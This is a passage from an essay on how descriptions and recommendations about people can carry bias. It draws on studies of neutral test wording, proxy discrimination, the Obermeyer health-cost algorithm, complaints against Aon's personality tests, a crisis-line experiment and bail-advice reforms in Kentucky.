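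Employers mainly need to know whether neutral scores still predict behaviour. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén, in *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, found that neutral scores predicted three sets of behaviours about as well as standard scores did. However, participants reported those behaviours themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the scores predict what a manager would observe. Bäckström (2021), in *The NB5I*, presented a full 120-item neutrally worded questionnaire and recommended it mainly for research that needs to tell traits apart. It is still uncertain whether neutral wording stops applicants who badly want a job from exaggerating their good qualities. A phrase that is neutral in Swedish may also sound like praise or criticism in another language.

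The evaluation that these questionnaires remove may reveal little about how a person comes across to others. A second paper called *Social desirability in personality inventories* found an evaluative factor in self-ratings and another in peer ratings, but the two did not correlate. Some of the evaluation in standard questionnaires comes from asking how well people do things rather than what they do. In *Five-factor personality inventories have a competence-related higher-order factor due to item phrasing* (2020), both experts and laypeople could identify the items that refer to competence, and the answers to those items formed their own general factor.

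All this makes the questions that Marta reads neutral, but the recruiter still receives a number labelled "conscientiousness", and few employers regard a low score as neutral. A developer can offer a cleaner measurement by using neutral questions, but would also have to change the labels to make the report less evaluative.

### Neutral words that suggest a gender

Physical descriptions seem more promising, because words such as "short hair" needn't praise or blame anyone. Image describers use them to avoid guessing someone's gender or race, but the words may still bring a gender to mind. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 such phrases for *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. Language models produced 170 of them, 96 came from six novels, and people looking at pictures of faces wrote the other 50. The researchers then gathered 14,706 ratings from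 304 people in the United States, who judged from 1 to 7 how likely it was that someone would say a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the attribute. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three, to avoid direct comparisons between genders.

Raters associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. But across the whole collection, the ratings for men and for women were only weakly correlated (-0.16), so the phrases did not simply divide into male and female ones. The correlation was -0.61 for the phrases that people had written about pictures, and 0.27 for those from novels, where an attribute that suited a woman also tended to suit a man. The people who wrote about the pictures had just rated how strongly each face suggested a woman, a man or a non-binary person, which may have led them to choose more gendered features.

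The study measures associations rather than decisions, since participants did not hire, reject or rate anyone. They judged what someone would be likely to say, which can reflect a stereotype they know but don't believe, or how common a feature is. They also saw each phrase alone, whereas a real description would combine several.

The finding shows that when "man" and "woman" are taken out, readers can often still guess which word was there. It doesn't show that these phrases are evaluative, since "broad shoulders" may suggest a man without suggesting that he is better or worse for it. Wan and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, and its predictions for phrases it had not seen correlated at 0.76 with the human averages. A developer could use such a tool to find the most strongly gendered wording before publishing a description.

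### When a fact depends on what it is for

The cases so far concern wording and selection. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people report the same facts when they know a judgement depends on them. They invented four simple rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each rule prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the rule if it was large, was badly groomed or appeared aggressive.

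For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 people labelled each one under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, participants never saw the rule and only answered whether each of the three features was present. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation if any answer was "yes". In the normative condition, participants read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

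Descriptive labels produced more violations under all four rules. The average share of participants whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive condition for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Results differed most in disputed cases. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 63% of the meals on which people in the descriptive condition had disagreed, compared with 38% of all the meals.

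In 11 of the 12 cases, participants who had to judge violations were also less likely to see the features. A slightly stricter reading of each feature can have a large effect, because one "yes" is enough. If 10% of people see each of three features, and their answers are independent, 27% will report at least one. If 15% see each feature, 39% will.

In a third condition, the researchers told people what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, but this didn't close the gap. Prejudice against protected groups is an unlikely cause, since the gap was largest for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless in a survey, but the owner could lose a home if a rule depends on it, so people applying the rule are less willing to call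 the dog large. This is inductive risk again, although the study didn't test the explanation directly.

The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. The researchers trained some models on the descriptive labels and others on the normative ones, then compared their outputs with new normative judgements. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often under all four rules. The people who labelled their training data had counted borderline features as present rather than giving them the benefit of the doubt. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data.

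The participants were online workers applying invented rules, and their lenient judgements weren't necessarily the right ones. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that developers can collect neutral facts first and leave all the evaluation for later. "Large" has no exact boundary, and people drew the line differently when they knew what depended on it. A developer who collects such labels without telling the labelers how they will be used still adopts a standard for borderline cases, and in this experiment that standard was harsher.

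### Which outputs can be nearly neutral

The claim that an output about a person can be free of evaluation is false if it includes the choice of what to report. A weaker claim is true of some outputs, namely that their wording and the rule behind them can be nearly neutral. McDowell's outsider suggests a practical test, which is whether someone with quite different values could apply the output correctly to a new person by following the written rule. Three phrases from a report on Marta would fare differently:

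| Output | A more neutral version | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk of leaving" | "Of 100 past clerks with this score, 30 left within a year" | Why to report leaving and not, for example, filing errors |
| "Conscientious" | "Agreed with 9 of 12 statements about keeping things in order" | Which statements to include |
| "Aggressive" | "Interrupted the interviewer four times in half an hour" | What counts as an interruption, and whether interruptions matter |

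The first two rewrites keep nearly everything the developer measured. Records of defined events, such as missed court dates, and a person's own answers to neutrally worded questions can also pass the test. Rewriting "aggressive" loses much more, because no list of countable acts covers everything people mean by the word. The same is true of "reliable" and "a good fit for the team", and of any free-text summary that has to pick out what is important about someone. If the hospital wants to know whether applicants are aggressive, somebody has to make that judgement, and the developer can at most tell the recruiter who made it and by what standard.

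## How can a description discriminate by group without naming the group?

A description can discriminate without naming a group when it reports something more common in one group than in another and somebody acts on it. "Agreed with 3 of 12 statements about enjoying company" mentions no disability and makes no evaluation, but autistic people tend to score lower than others on extraversion. A hospital that chooses receptionists by this count will probably turn away a larger share of its autistic applicants, even if nobody there considers autism.

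### Where proxies come from

Sex, race and disability affect so much of a person's life that many parts of an application can reflect them. Suppose the hospital deletes sex from its files, but three yes-or-no features remain: a career break, a part-time job and experience of caring for relatives. Each is true of 70% of the women and 30% of the men, half the applicants are women, and the features are independent of each other within each sex. Someone who guesses an applicant's sex from one feature will be right 70% of the time. But 34.3% of the women (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and only 2.7% of the men (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) have all three features, so 93% of the applicants with all three are women. Real files can contain hundreds of features, which may make sex even easier to guess.

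A proxy does harm only when somebody uses it. A model gives weight to a feature if it helps predict the outcome the developer chose, regardless of why it does. A career break might predict low performance ratings because the applicant's skills are out of date, or only because most people with career breaks are women and a former manager marked women down.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that deleting the protected characteristic pushes a model towards proxies. If being a woman helps to predict the ratings and the model has no data on sex, it will give weight to other traits that differ between women and men. Forbidding the obvious proxies, such as postcodes for race, shifts the weight to less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz call this "virtually inevitable" when a law bans the use of a predictive characteristic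 and no permitted data capture the same information more directly.

Their argument applies best to models that search large amounts of data for correlations. By contrast, people chose the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment, and anyone can read the list and ask why each one is included.

### When the use of a proxy is proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to whoever adopts it at least partly because it has that effect. The adopter may want to harm the group, or may use the practice to benefit indirectly from information about group membership that helps predict something they care about.

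Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that looks at whether people shop at a men's clothing store. Developers use such details because what they want to know can be impossible or too expensive to observe, as Sloan and Warner (2019) explain in *The Proxy Problem*. Suppose 12% of men and 8% of women make a claim each year, wherever they buy their clothes. If 90% of the store's customers are men, 11.6% of its customers will make a claim. If only 30% of other drivers are men, 9.2% of them will. A model without data on gender will therefore set higher prices for the store's customers, including a woman who buys shirts there for her husband.

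Adding gender to the model shows that the store was a proxy for it. Men claim at 12% whether or not they shop there, so the store no longer helps predict claims. One remedy is therefore to train the model with gender included, so that the store gets no weight, and then calculate everyone's premium using the same average value for gender. The insurer has to collect data on gender to do this.

People disagree about whether proxy discrimination requires intent. Lawyers traditionally assumed that it did. Their standard example was redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, excluding Black customers without mentioning race. Prince and Schwarcz reply that a firm may know only that a practice works. An insurer that programs a model to minimise claims may not know that the model uses the clothing store, let alone why. It is reasonable to blame the redlining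 firm more, but the insurer's customers pay the higher premium whether or not anybody intended it.

Prince and Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy for a group only if it is predictive because of its link to that group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. They count this as proxy discrimination by genetic information, because membership predicts claims as a result of members being more likely to have a family history of these cancers. They don't count it as proxy discrimination by race, even if most of those who pay more are Black, because membership would probably predict claims just as well in a model that included race. They call the racial effect "fortuitous".

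That distinction might not comfort a Black member of the group. Prince and Schwarcz accept that unequal effects can matter on their own, but treat them as a separate issue. The distinction does help in choosing a remedy, because controlling for race would not reduce the higher premiums in this case. Another approach is to ask how strong a proxy is instead of why it works. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on "permissible proxy power" as they learn more about what different variables reveal.

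Under US employment law, indirect discrimination requires an unequal effect, but not intent or this kind of link. The size of that effect depends on more than the score.

### One set of scores, two thresholds

Suppose a trait score follows a bell curve in two groups of applicants. The average is 50 in one group and 45 in the other, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 in both. The averages therefore differ by half a standard deviation. That is a moderate gap, and nearly a third of the lower-scoring group still do better than the average member of the higher-scoring group. The hospital selects everyone at or above a threshold:

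| Threshold | Selected from the higher-scoring group | Selected from the lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| 40 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |

The second group's rate is much lower because a threshold of 55 is one standard deviation above that group's average but only half a standard deviation above the first group's.

In 1978, American agencies set out a rule of thumb for such cases, the four-fifths rule, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A selection process shows signs of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Using the same scores, the hospital fails this test with a threshold of 55 and passes with a threshold of 40. In this example, it passes only if it accepts at least about 81% of the higher-scoring group. A very selective employer with a threshold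 of 70 would select 2.3% of the higher-scoring group and 0.6% of the other, a ratio of 27%.

The rule is a rough screen, not a definition of discrimination. At both thresholds in the table, the groups' selection rates differ by 15 percentage points, so with 1,000 applicants from each group, the lower-scoring group gets 150 fewer places. At the threshold that passes the rule, the hospital rejects 30.9% of the lower-scoring group and 15.9% of the other, so a member of the lower-scoring group is almost twice as likely to be rejected.

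The difference in selection rates comes from the gap between the groups' average scores. If both groups had the same average as well as the same spread, every threshold would select equal shares of each. With the gap, any threshold that selects some applicants and rejects others will select a smaller share of the lower-scoring group, and the threshold determines how much smaller. A developer who promises that such a test has "no adverse impact" is therefore making a promise that depends on thresholds its customers will set. Customers can reduce the effect by lowering the threshold, but they can't remove it unless they accept everybody. Separate thresholds for each group could equalize the shares, but US law forbids employers to set them by race or sex.

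This arithmetic doesn't show where the gap came from. The groups may really differ in the trait, or the questions may measure it less accurately for one group. The developer may also have chosen to predict the wrong thing.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm did not use race. Using records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital, the researchers compared each patient's risk score with how ill the patient was.

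At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the score at which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. They also had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

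The cause was the developer's choice to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

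Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions on the same kind of data. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted cost, and about 27% in the version that predicted active chronic conditions. The versions differed much less in how well they identified expensive or sick patients. The researchers and the developer also tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the racial gap in illness by 84%.

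Searching the inputs for proxies would have missed the main fault here. The name of the output also mattered. A nurse who reads "high risk" assumes that the patient is ill. If the output had been called "high expected cost", the nurse might have asked about ill patients whose care was expected to cost little.

### Personality tests and disability

Aon, a consulting company, sells employers a personality test called ADEPT-15, which scores applicants on 15 traits. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company for deceptive marketing and unfair practices. ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that Aon advertised its tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact", although several of the traits are close proxies for disabilities:

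| Trait in ADEPT-15 | What it covers | Disability it allegedly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Emotional intelligence | Autism |
| Liveliness | Being outgoing, energetic and socially confident | Autism |
| Flexibility | Being adaptable and open-minded | Autism |
| Positivity | Being happy, optimistic and resilient | Depression and anxiety |
| Composure | Being calm and relaxed | Depression and anxiety |

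Applicants taking ADEPT-15 choose between paired statements, which Aon generally matches for social desirability to make it harder to fake a good personality. This matching resembles the neutral wording that Bäckström and colleagues developed. It may make the questions less evaluative, but it can't make autistic and non-autistic people give the same answers.

The ACLU cites a statement that its client, an autistic applicant, recalled: "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". Very similar statements appear in questionnaires that clinicians use when assessing people for autism. The ACLU also cites a 2019 analysis of many earlier studies, which found that autistic people tend to score higher on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, and lower on the other four Big Five traits. Ten of Aon's 15 traits are based on the Big Five.

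This evidence makes a gap on ADEPT-15 likely but doesn't measure it, because it doesn't include ADEPT-15 scores from people with and without these disabilities. Aon apparently hadn't measured it either. According to the ACLU, the test's 166 pages of technical documentation mention only one precaution about disability, a review by outside attorneys, and give words such as "seeing" and "hearing" as examples. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the legal news service Law360 that makers of hiring tools tend to ignore effects on disabled people more than effects by race, gender or age.

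Some of the scores may also carry little information about the person. When people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, their scores for Awareness correlated at only 0.44. Aon itself advises employers not to invest in tests below 0.7, and 10 of the test's 15 traits fell short of that.

The complaint also covers Aon's video interviews, in which software turns an applicant's speech into text and then scores phrases as signs of the same traits. A 2020 study found that IBM's speech recognition made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Aon's product used an IBM service, though perhaps not the same version. If the transcripts are less accurate for Black applicants, a Black applicant and a white applicant could give the same answer and get different scores.

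The evidence of a racial gap is more direct because it comes from Aon's own study of gridChallenge, a memory test that looks like a game. Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations below white ones, almost exactly the gap in the example above. The gaps for Asian, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers were 0.35 to 0.38. The ACLU accepts that the effect on hiring depends on the employer's cut-off and what else the employer considers. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have analysed the test's adverse impact in any other way.

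Aon told the news site Legal Dive that its tools follow industry best practices and legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them "in addition to other screenings and reviews". Other screenings could reduce the effect of a low score, but they don't help an applicant whom the employer has already screened out. In its reply, Aon didn't address whether the traits correlate with disability.

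Jones's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed in federal court that December, accuses Aon and MarketStar, a sales company that used both tests, of discriminating by race and disability. Dustin Jones is biracial and has diagnoses including autism, PTSD and depression. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had dismissed his earlier charge, which left him free to sue. He alleges that MarketStar used the tests to reject people automatically, but he also says he had interviews there, so his scores may not have ended his application.

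His lawsuit also misapplies the four-fifths rule by comparing the groups' average scores instead of their selection rates. A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. Averages of 45 and 50 give a ratio of 0.9, but if the developer subtracts 30 from everybody's score, the averages become 15 and 20 and the ratio falls to 0.75, even though nobody's rank changes. Neither the lawsuit nor the FTC complaint appears to have led to a public ruling yet on whether the tests discriminate.

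The ACLU has made similar allegations about another developer, Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test has applicants match facial expressions to emotions. In October 2026 it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company. ACLU (2026) argues that the test is so close to clinical tests for autism that using it may amount to asking about a disability, which employers may not do before making a conditional job offer. If that is right, the description could be unlawful even if the employer never rejected anyone because of it.

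### When the trait matters for the job

A gap between groups isn't always a reason to drop a description. Suppose the hospital also needs someone to sit with distressed relatives in the emergency department. Recognising how people feel is a large part of that job, so the hospital may be justified in testing for it even if the test screens out more autistic applicants. That justification wouldn't apply to Marta, who would work alone in a basement with the files.

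US disability law makes a similar distinction. An employer may use a test that tends to screen out disabled people only if the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the applicant couldn't do the job even with a reasonable accommodation. The ACLU doubts that ADEPT-15 could meet this standard for most jobs, because Aon markets it for "all functions and roles" and includes it in a package for drivers and machine operators. This is a good argument against marketing the test so broadly, but a particular employer might still be able to justify testing a particular trait.

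To justify using the awareness score, the employer needs to show more than a correlation with good ratings. Awareness might predict ratings because perceptive employees work better with others. It might also predict them because managers mark down people who avoid eye contact. In that case, the score is useful partly because it picks out autistic people, which is close to proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

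In US employment law, someone who challenges a relevant test for its effects by race or sex can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less unequal effects and that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose a short filing exercise predicts good clerks as well as the trait score does, but the groups' average results on it differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the hospital still selects 30.9% of the higher-scoring group, it will select 24.2% of the other group instead of 15.9%, raising the ratio from 0.51 to 0.78. That is just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the hospital would struggle to explain why it preferred the trait score.

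Alternatives rarely match so perfectly. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* notes that comparing two algorithms is easier when they achieve the same result than when their results are merely comparable. If the filing exercise were slightly worse at finding good clerks, someone would have to decide how much accuracy the hospital should give up for a fairer outcome, because statistics can't determine that.

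The article suggests leaving the search for alternatives to the people who sue, as long as they can get the testing data. That condition is hard to meet. The ACLU found Aon's technical documentation on the company's Norwegian support site, and Aon disabled the link sometime after the ACLU filed discrimination charges. A rejected applicant without such documents cannot know the size of the gap, and would also have to find out what threshold the employer used.

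## Do people discriminate less when shown a description than when given a recommendation?

People probably discriminate less when shown a description instead of a recommendation if the recommendation is biased and they are not. An experiment on emergency calls supports this, though parts of the evidence are weak. But a recommendation can also make decisions fairer or more lenient than users would make alone, and removing it then does harm. A description can carry bias too, as Aon's trait scores may, so the effect also depends on how readily users act on each kind of output.

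### Flags and recommendations on a crisis line

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) directly compared descriptions with recommendations in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decide whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could lead to a violent man injuring the medical team, or to the police harming a man who was no danger to anyone.

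Different participants read about the same emergency, but the researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants decided without any AI. The other four saw output from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained further for the study. Two of these four saw output from a biased version, which was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to produce that bias.

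The researchers also varied the wording. Some participants read a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others read a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. The first figure in each pair compares African-American men with Caucasian men, and the second compares Muslim men with men whose religion the summary didn't mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

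| What participants saw | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 / 1.49 | 1.55 / 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 / 1.01 | 1.14 / 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 / 0.79 | 1.02 / 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. If clinicians would call the police on 40% of Caucasian men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police on about 51% of African-American men in the same situations.

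The contrast between flags and recommendations is more surprising because participants already had instructions to call the police if they expected violence. Anyone who believed the flag therefore knew what to do. The recommendation gave participants little more information about the man, but they were much more likely to act on it than on the flag.

### Did the flags protect anyone, or did people ignore them?

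The non-experts barely used the flags. A recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of calling by 2.87 with the unbiased model and 3.82 with the biased one. A flag multiplied the odds by 1.18 and 0.99 respectively, neither significantly different from 1. Ignoring the flags protects people from a biased model, but no more than switching the system off would, and it means the flags can't help them spot a violent patient.

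The results for clinicians are more encouraging because they used good information and disregarded bad information. Their odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 1.57 when the unbiased model flagged a call, but the biased model's flags had no significant effect (a factor of 0.87). The difference between these two effects is only borderline significant, at roughly the 5% level.

Adam and colleagues don't know why clinicians treated the two models differently. They suggest that the biased model may have been less credible because it pointed to the police too often. If so, clinicians might not resist a subtler bias, since a model that flagged a believable number of men, but the wrong ones, would give them less reason for suspicion.

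The results for flags are also imprecise. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so the flags might have made clinicians less likely to call the police on these men, or they might have had as large an effect as the recommendations did.

The main tables analyse each group of participants separately, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can still be compatible with the same underlying effect. Dividing the odds ratio for biased recommendations by the one for biased flags gives a more direct, if rough, comparison. The intervals below follow from the published ones:

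| Recommendation effect divided by flag effect | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 1.38 (0.80 to 2.36) | 1.52 (0.96 to 2.40) |
| Muslim men | 1.89 (1.08 to 3.30) | 2.07 (1.28 to 3.35) |

For Muslim men, biased recommendations clearly produced more discrimination than biased flags. For African-American men, the evidence suggests the same but isn't conclusive for either clinicians or non-experts alone. Combining the two groups gives a ratio of 1.46, with an interval that only just excludes 1 (1.03 to 2.07).

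Wording may not explain the whole difference. Participants in the recommendation groups got advice on every call, including advice to send medical help, while those in the flag groups saw a message on only some calls. Regular advice might have encouraged people to rely on the model.

It is also uncertain how people with stronger prejudices would respond. Participants showed no significant bias without AI, but the men's identities were explicit in the summaries. In one, the man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a picture might have revealed biases that this method missed. A prejudiced user might believe a flag about a Black man more readily than one about a white man.

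GPT-2 is long outdated, but that is a minor problem for this experiment because participants read one short message at a time, and the model's quality affected only which calls got which message. Changes in people since the experiment took place in 2021 could matter more. Someone who now consults AI every day might take a flag more seriously, or might have learned to doubt it.

### Adding advice to a score in Kentucky

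Albright studied Kentucky's bail reform. It allows a similar comparison with real decisions because judges could already hear the predicted risk when the advice against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants began in June 2011. People who can't pay bail may stay in jail until trial. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

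The prediction came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, worth up to 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. A court officer phoned the judge and said whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but didn't give the exact score. The judge then decided within a few minutes. The judge could override the new advice by giving just a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

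The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. To match existing practice, the advice to release without money bail would have had to apply only to scores below 4, instead of below 14. Choosing between those thresholds meant deciding how lenient courts should be.

Albright used two methods to estimate the effect. The first compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation. If judges had become more lenient in general that June, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

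The second method looks only at defendants near the threshold. After the reform, crossing from a score of 14 to a score of 13 raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gap was not due to the advice, because defendants with a score of 14 were also labeled "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony record. Before the reform, those two differences existed without the advice, and the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 percentage points for the advice. About 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is an increase of nearly 40% for defendants near the threshold.

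The estimate needs a further correction because the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change could therefore come from judges hearing the description for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice doesn't. The rate of lenient decisions changed by 7.9 points across that boundary before the reform and 9.9 points afterwards. If the label always has the same effect when judges use it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the reform (7.9 / 9.9).

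The remaining 20% of cases could account for only a little of the effect at the higher threshold. If L is the effect of using the label "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the advice is 6.2 - 0.2L. The label was in use in 80% of cases before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points, so L is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. The advice therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright summarises this as a 30-40% rise in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

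Another check uses people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to recognise them as low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points after the reform, from 66%.

Many people who face money bail can pay it, so sparing defendants money bail does not always change whether they stay in jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that reforms meant to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little to no effect on incarceration rates, even though the risk-assessment tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. In Kentucky, the advice considerably changed the terms judges set but apparently had much less effect on who stayed in jail.

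### Why advice can matter when the prediction stays the same

Albright's explanation is that the advice reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. As McKay points out, the mistake is visible when a released defendant fails to appear in court. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have appeared.

In the model, a judge either requires money bail or releases the defendant without it, whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 10 to releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and a loss of 2 to keeping someone in jail. Half of the people who face money bail stay in jail, so requiring it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 2, or 1. Releasing a defendant without money bail has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the probability that the defendant misses court or is arrested again. The judge therefore releases a defendant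 without money bail only if p is below 10%.

Now suppose the legislature recommends release and takes some of the blame, so the judge's share falls from 10 to 4. The judge will release people if 4p is less than 1, which means a risk below 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released instead of detained, although the prediction hasn't changed.

The results show that the advice did more than inform judges about risk, but they don't establish that blame is the reason. Judges may have respected the legislature's wishes or wanted to avoid having to explain an override. Either motive would also make decisions more lenient even if the predictions stayed the same. These explanations have different implications for commercial software, because a software company has less authority than a legislature and may be a less convincing party to blame.

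Albright also gives two examples of the opposite pressure, fear of the consequences of being too lenient. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could let a patient go after a system had rated the patient high risk.

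Both cases involve descriptions as much as recommendations. A high score in the file can embarrass a user later even if it came with no recommendation. Without a recommendation, users may therefore still feel pressure from a high score but lose the protection of a lenient recommendation.

### The same advice for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, from March 2024, Albright found that the advice benefited white defendants more. It raised the rate of lenient bail by an estimated 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates before the reform, but afterwards white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it. The pattern also held among defendants with identical scores.

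The advice was the same for everyone with a given score. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, since their scores were higher on average. The actual gap after the reform was larger, at 9.3 points, because judges could depart from the advice.

Most of the difference arose because some judges followed the advice more than others, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose defendants were more often Black responded less to the advice in all their cases.

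Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, of whom 30% are Black in the first county and 2% in the second. Before the reform, judges in both counties grant lenient bail to 31% of these defendants. After the reform, they grant it to 36% of defendants of each race in the first county and 50% in the second. Across both counties, 44% of white defendants now get lenient bail but only 37% of Black defendants do, even though no judge has treated two defendants differently because of their race.

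Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the reform in 2018, had found much the same. Judges with more white defendants became more lenient, and racial disparities did not change once she allowed for courts responding differently over time. It is uncertain why places differed. Albright suggested that judges in more racially mixed areas may expect less political protection from the advice, but the link with racial mix was no longer statistically significant when the model included whether a county was rural.

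The finding does not appear in the April 2025 version, where Albright uses race only as a control variable, and the current abstract doesn't mention race. Albright hasn't withdrawn the result, and Stevenson's work supports the main pattern, but the paper's argument no longer includes the result. It is best treated as a plausible warning that adding a fair recommendation to a score can widen a racial gap, even when it makes decisions more lenient for both groups.

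### Removing the option of release

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change to the tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to help officers decide whether to detain people. The tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release.

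Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date. The share of people whom officers released, on bond or otherwise, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

Before the change, officers rejected recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never rejected recommendations to detain. Even so, releases fell by about half after ICE removed the recommendation to release. This could fit Albright's explanation, because an officer who released someone on the tool's advice could point to that advice if something went wrong. ICE officers also answer to supervisors and have less independence than judges.

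But the change didn't replace recommendations with descriptions, since the tool still recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases afterward. ICE also altered the scores for flight risk and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation. The data don't include race or nationality, so the study can't show whether some groups lost more than others.

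The case still shows that it matters a great deal which recommendations an institution removes. A tool that may recommend detention but not release isn't partly neutral, because it supports officers who want to detain someone and leaves those who favour release to justify the decision alone.

### Biased advice about equally good applicants

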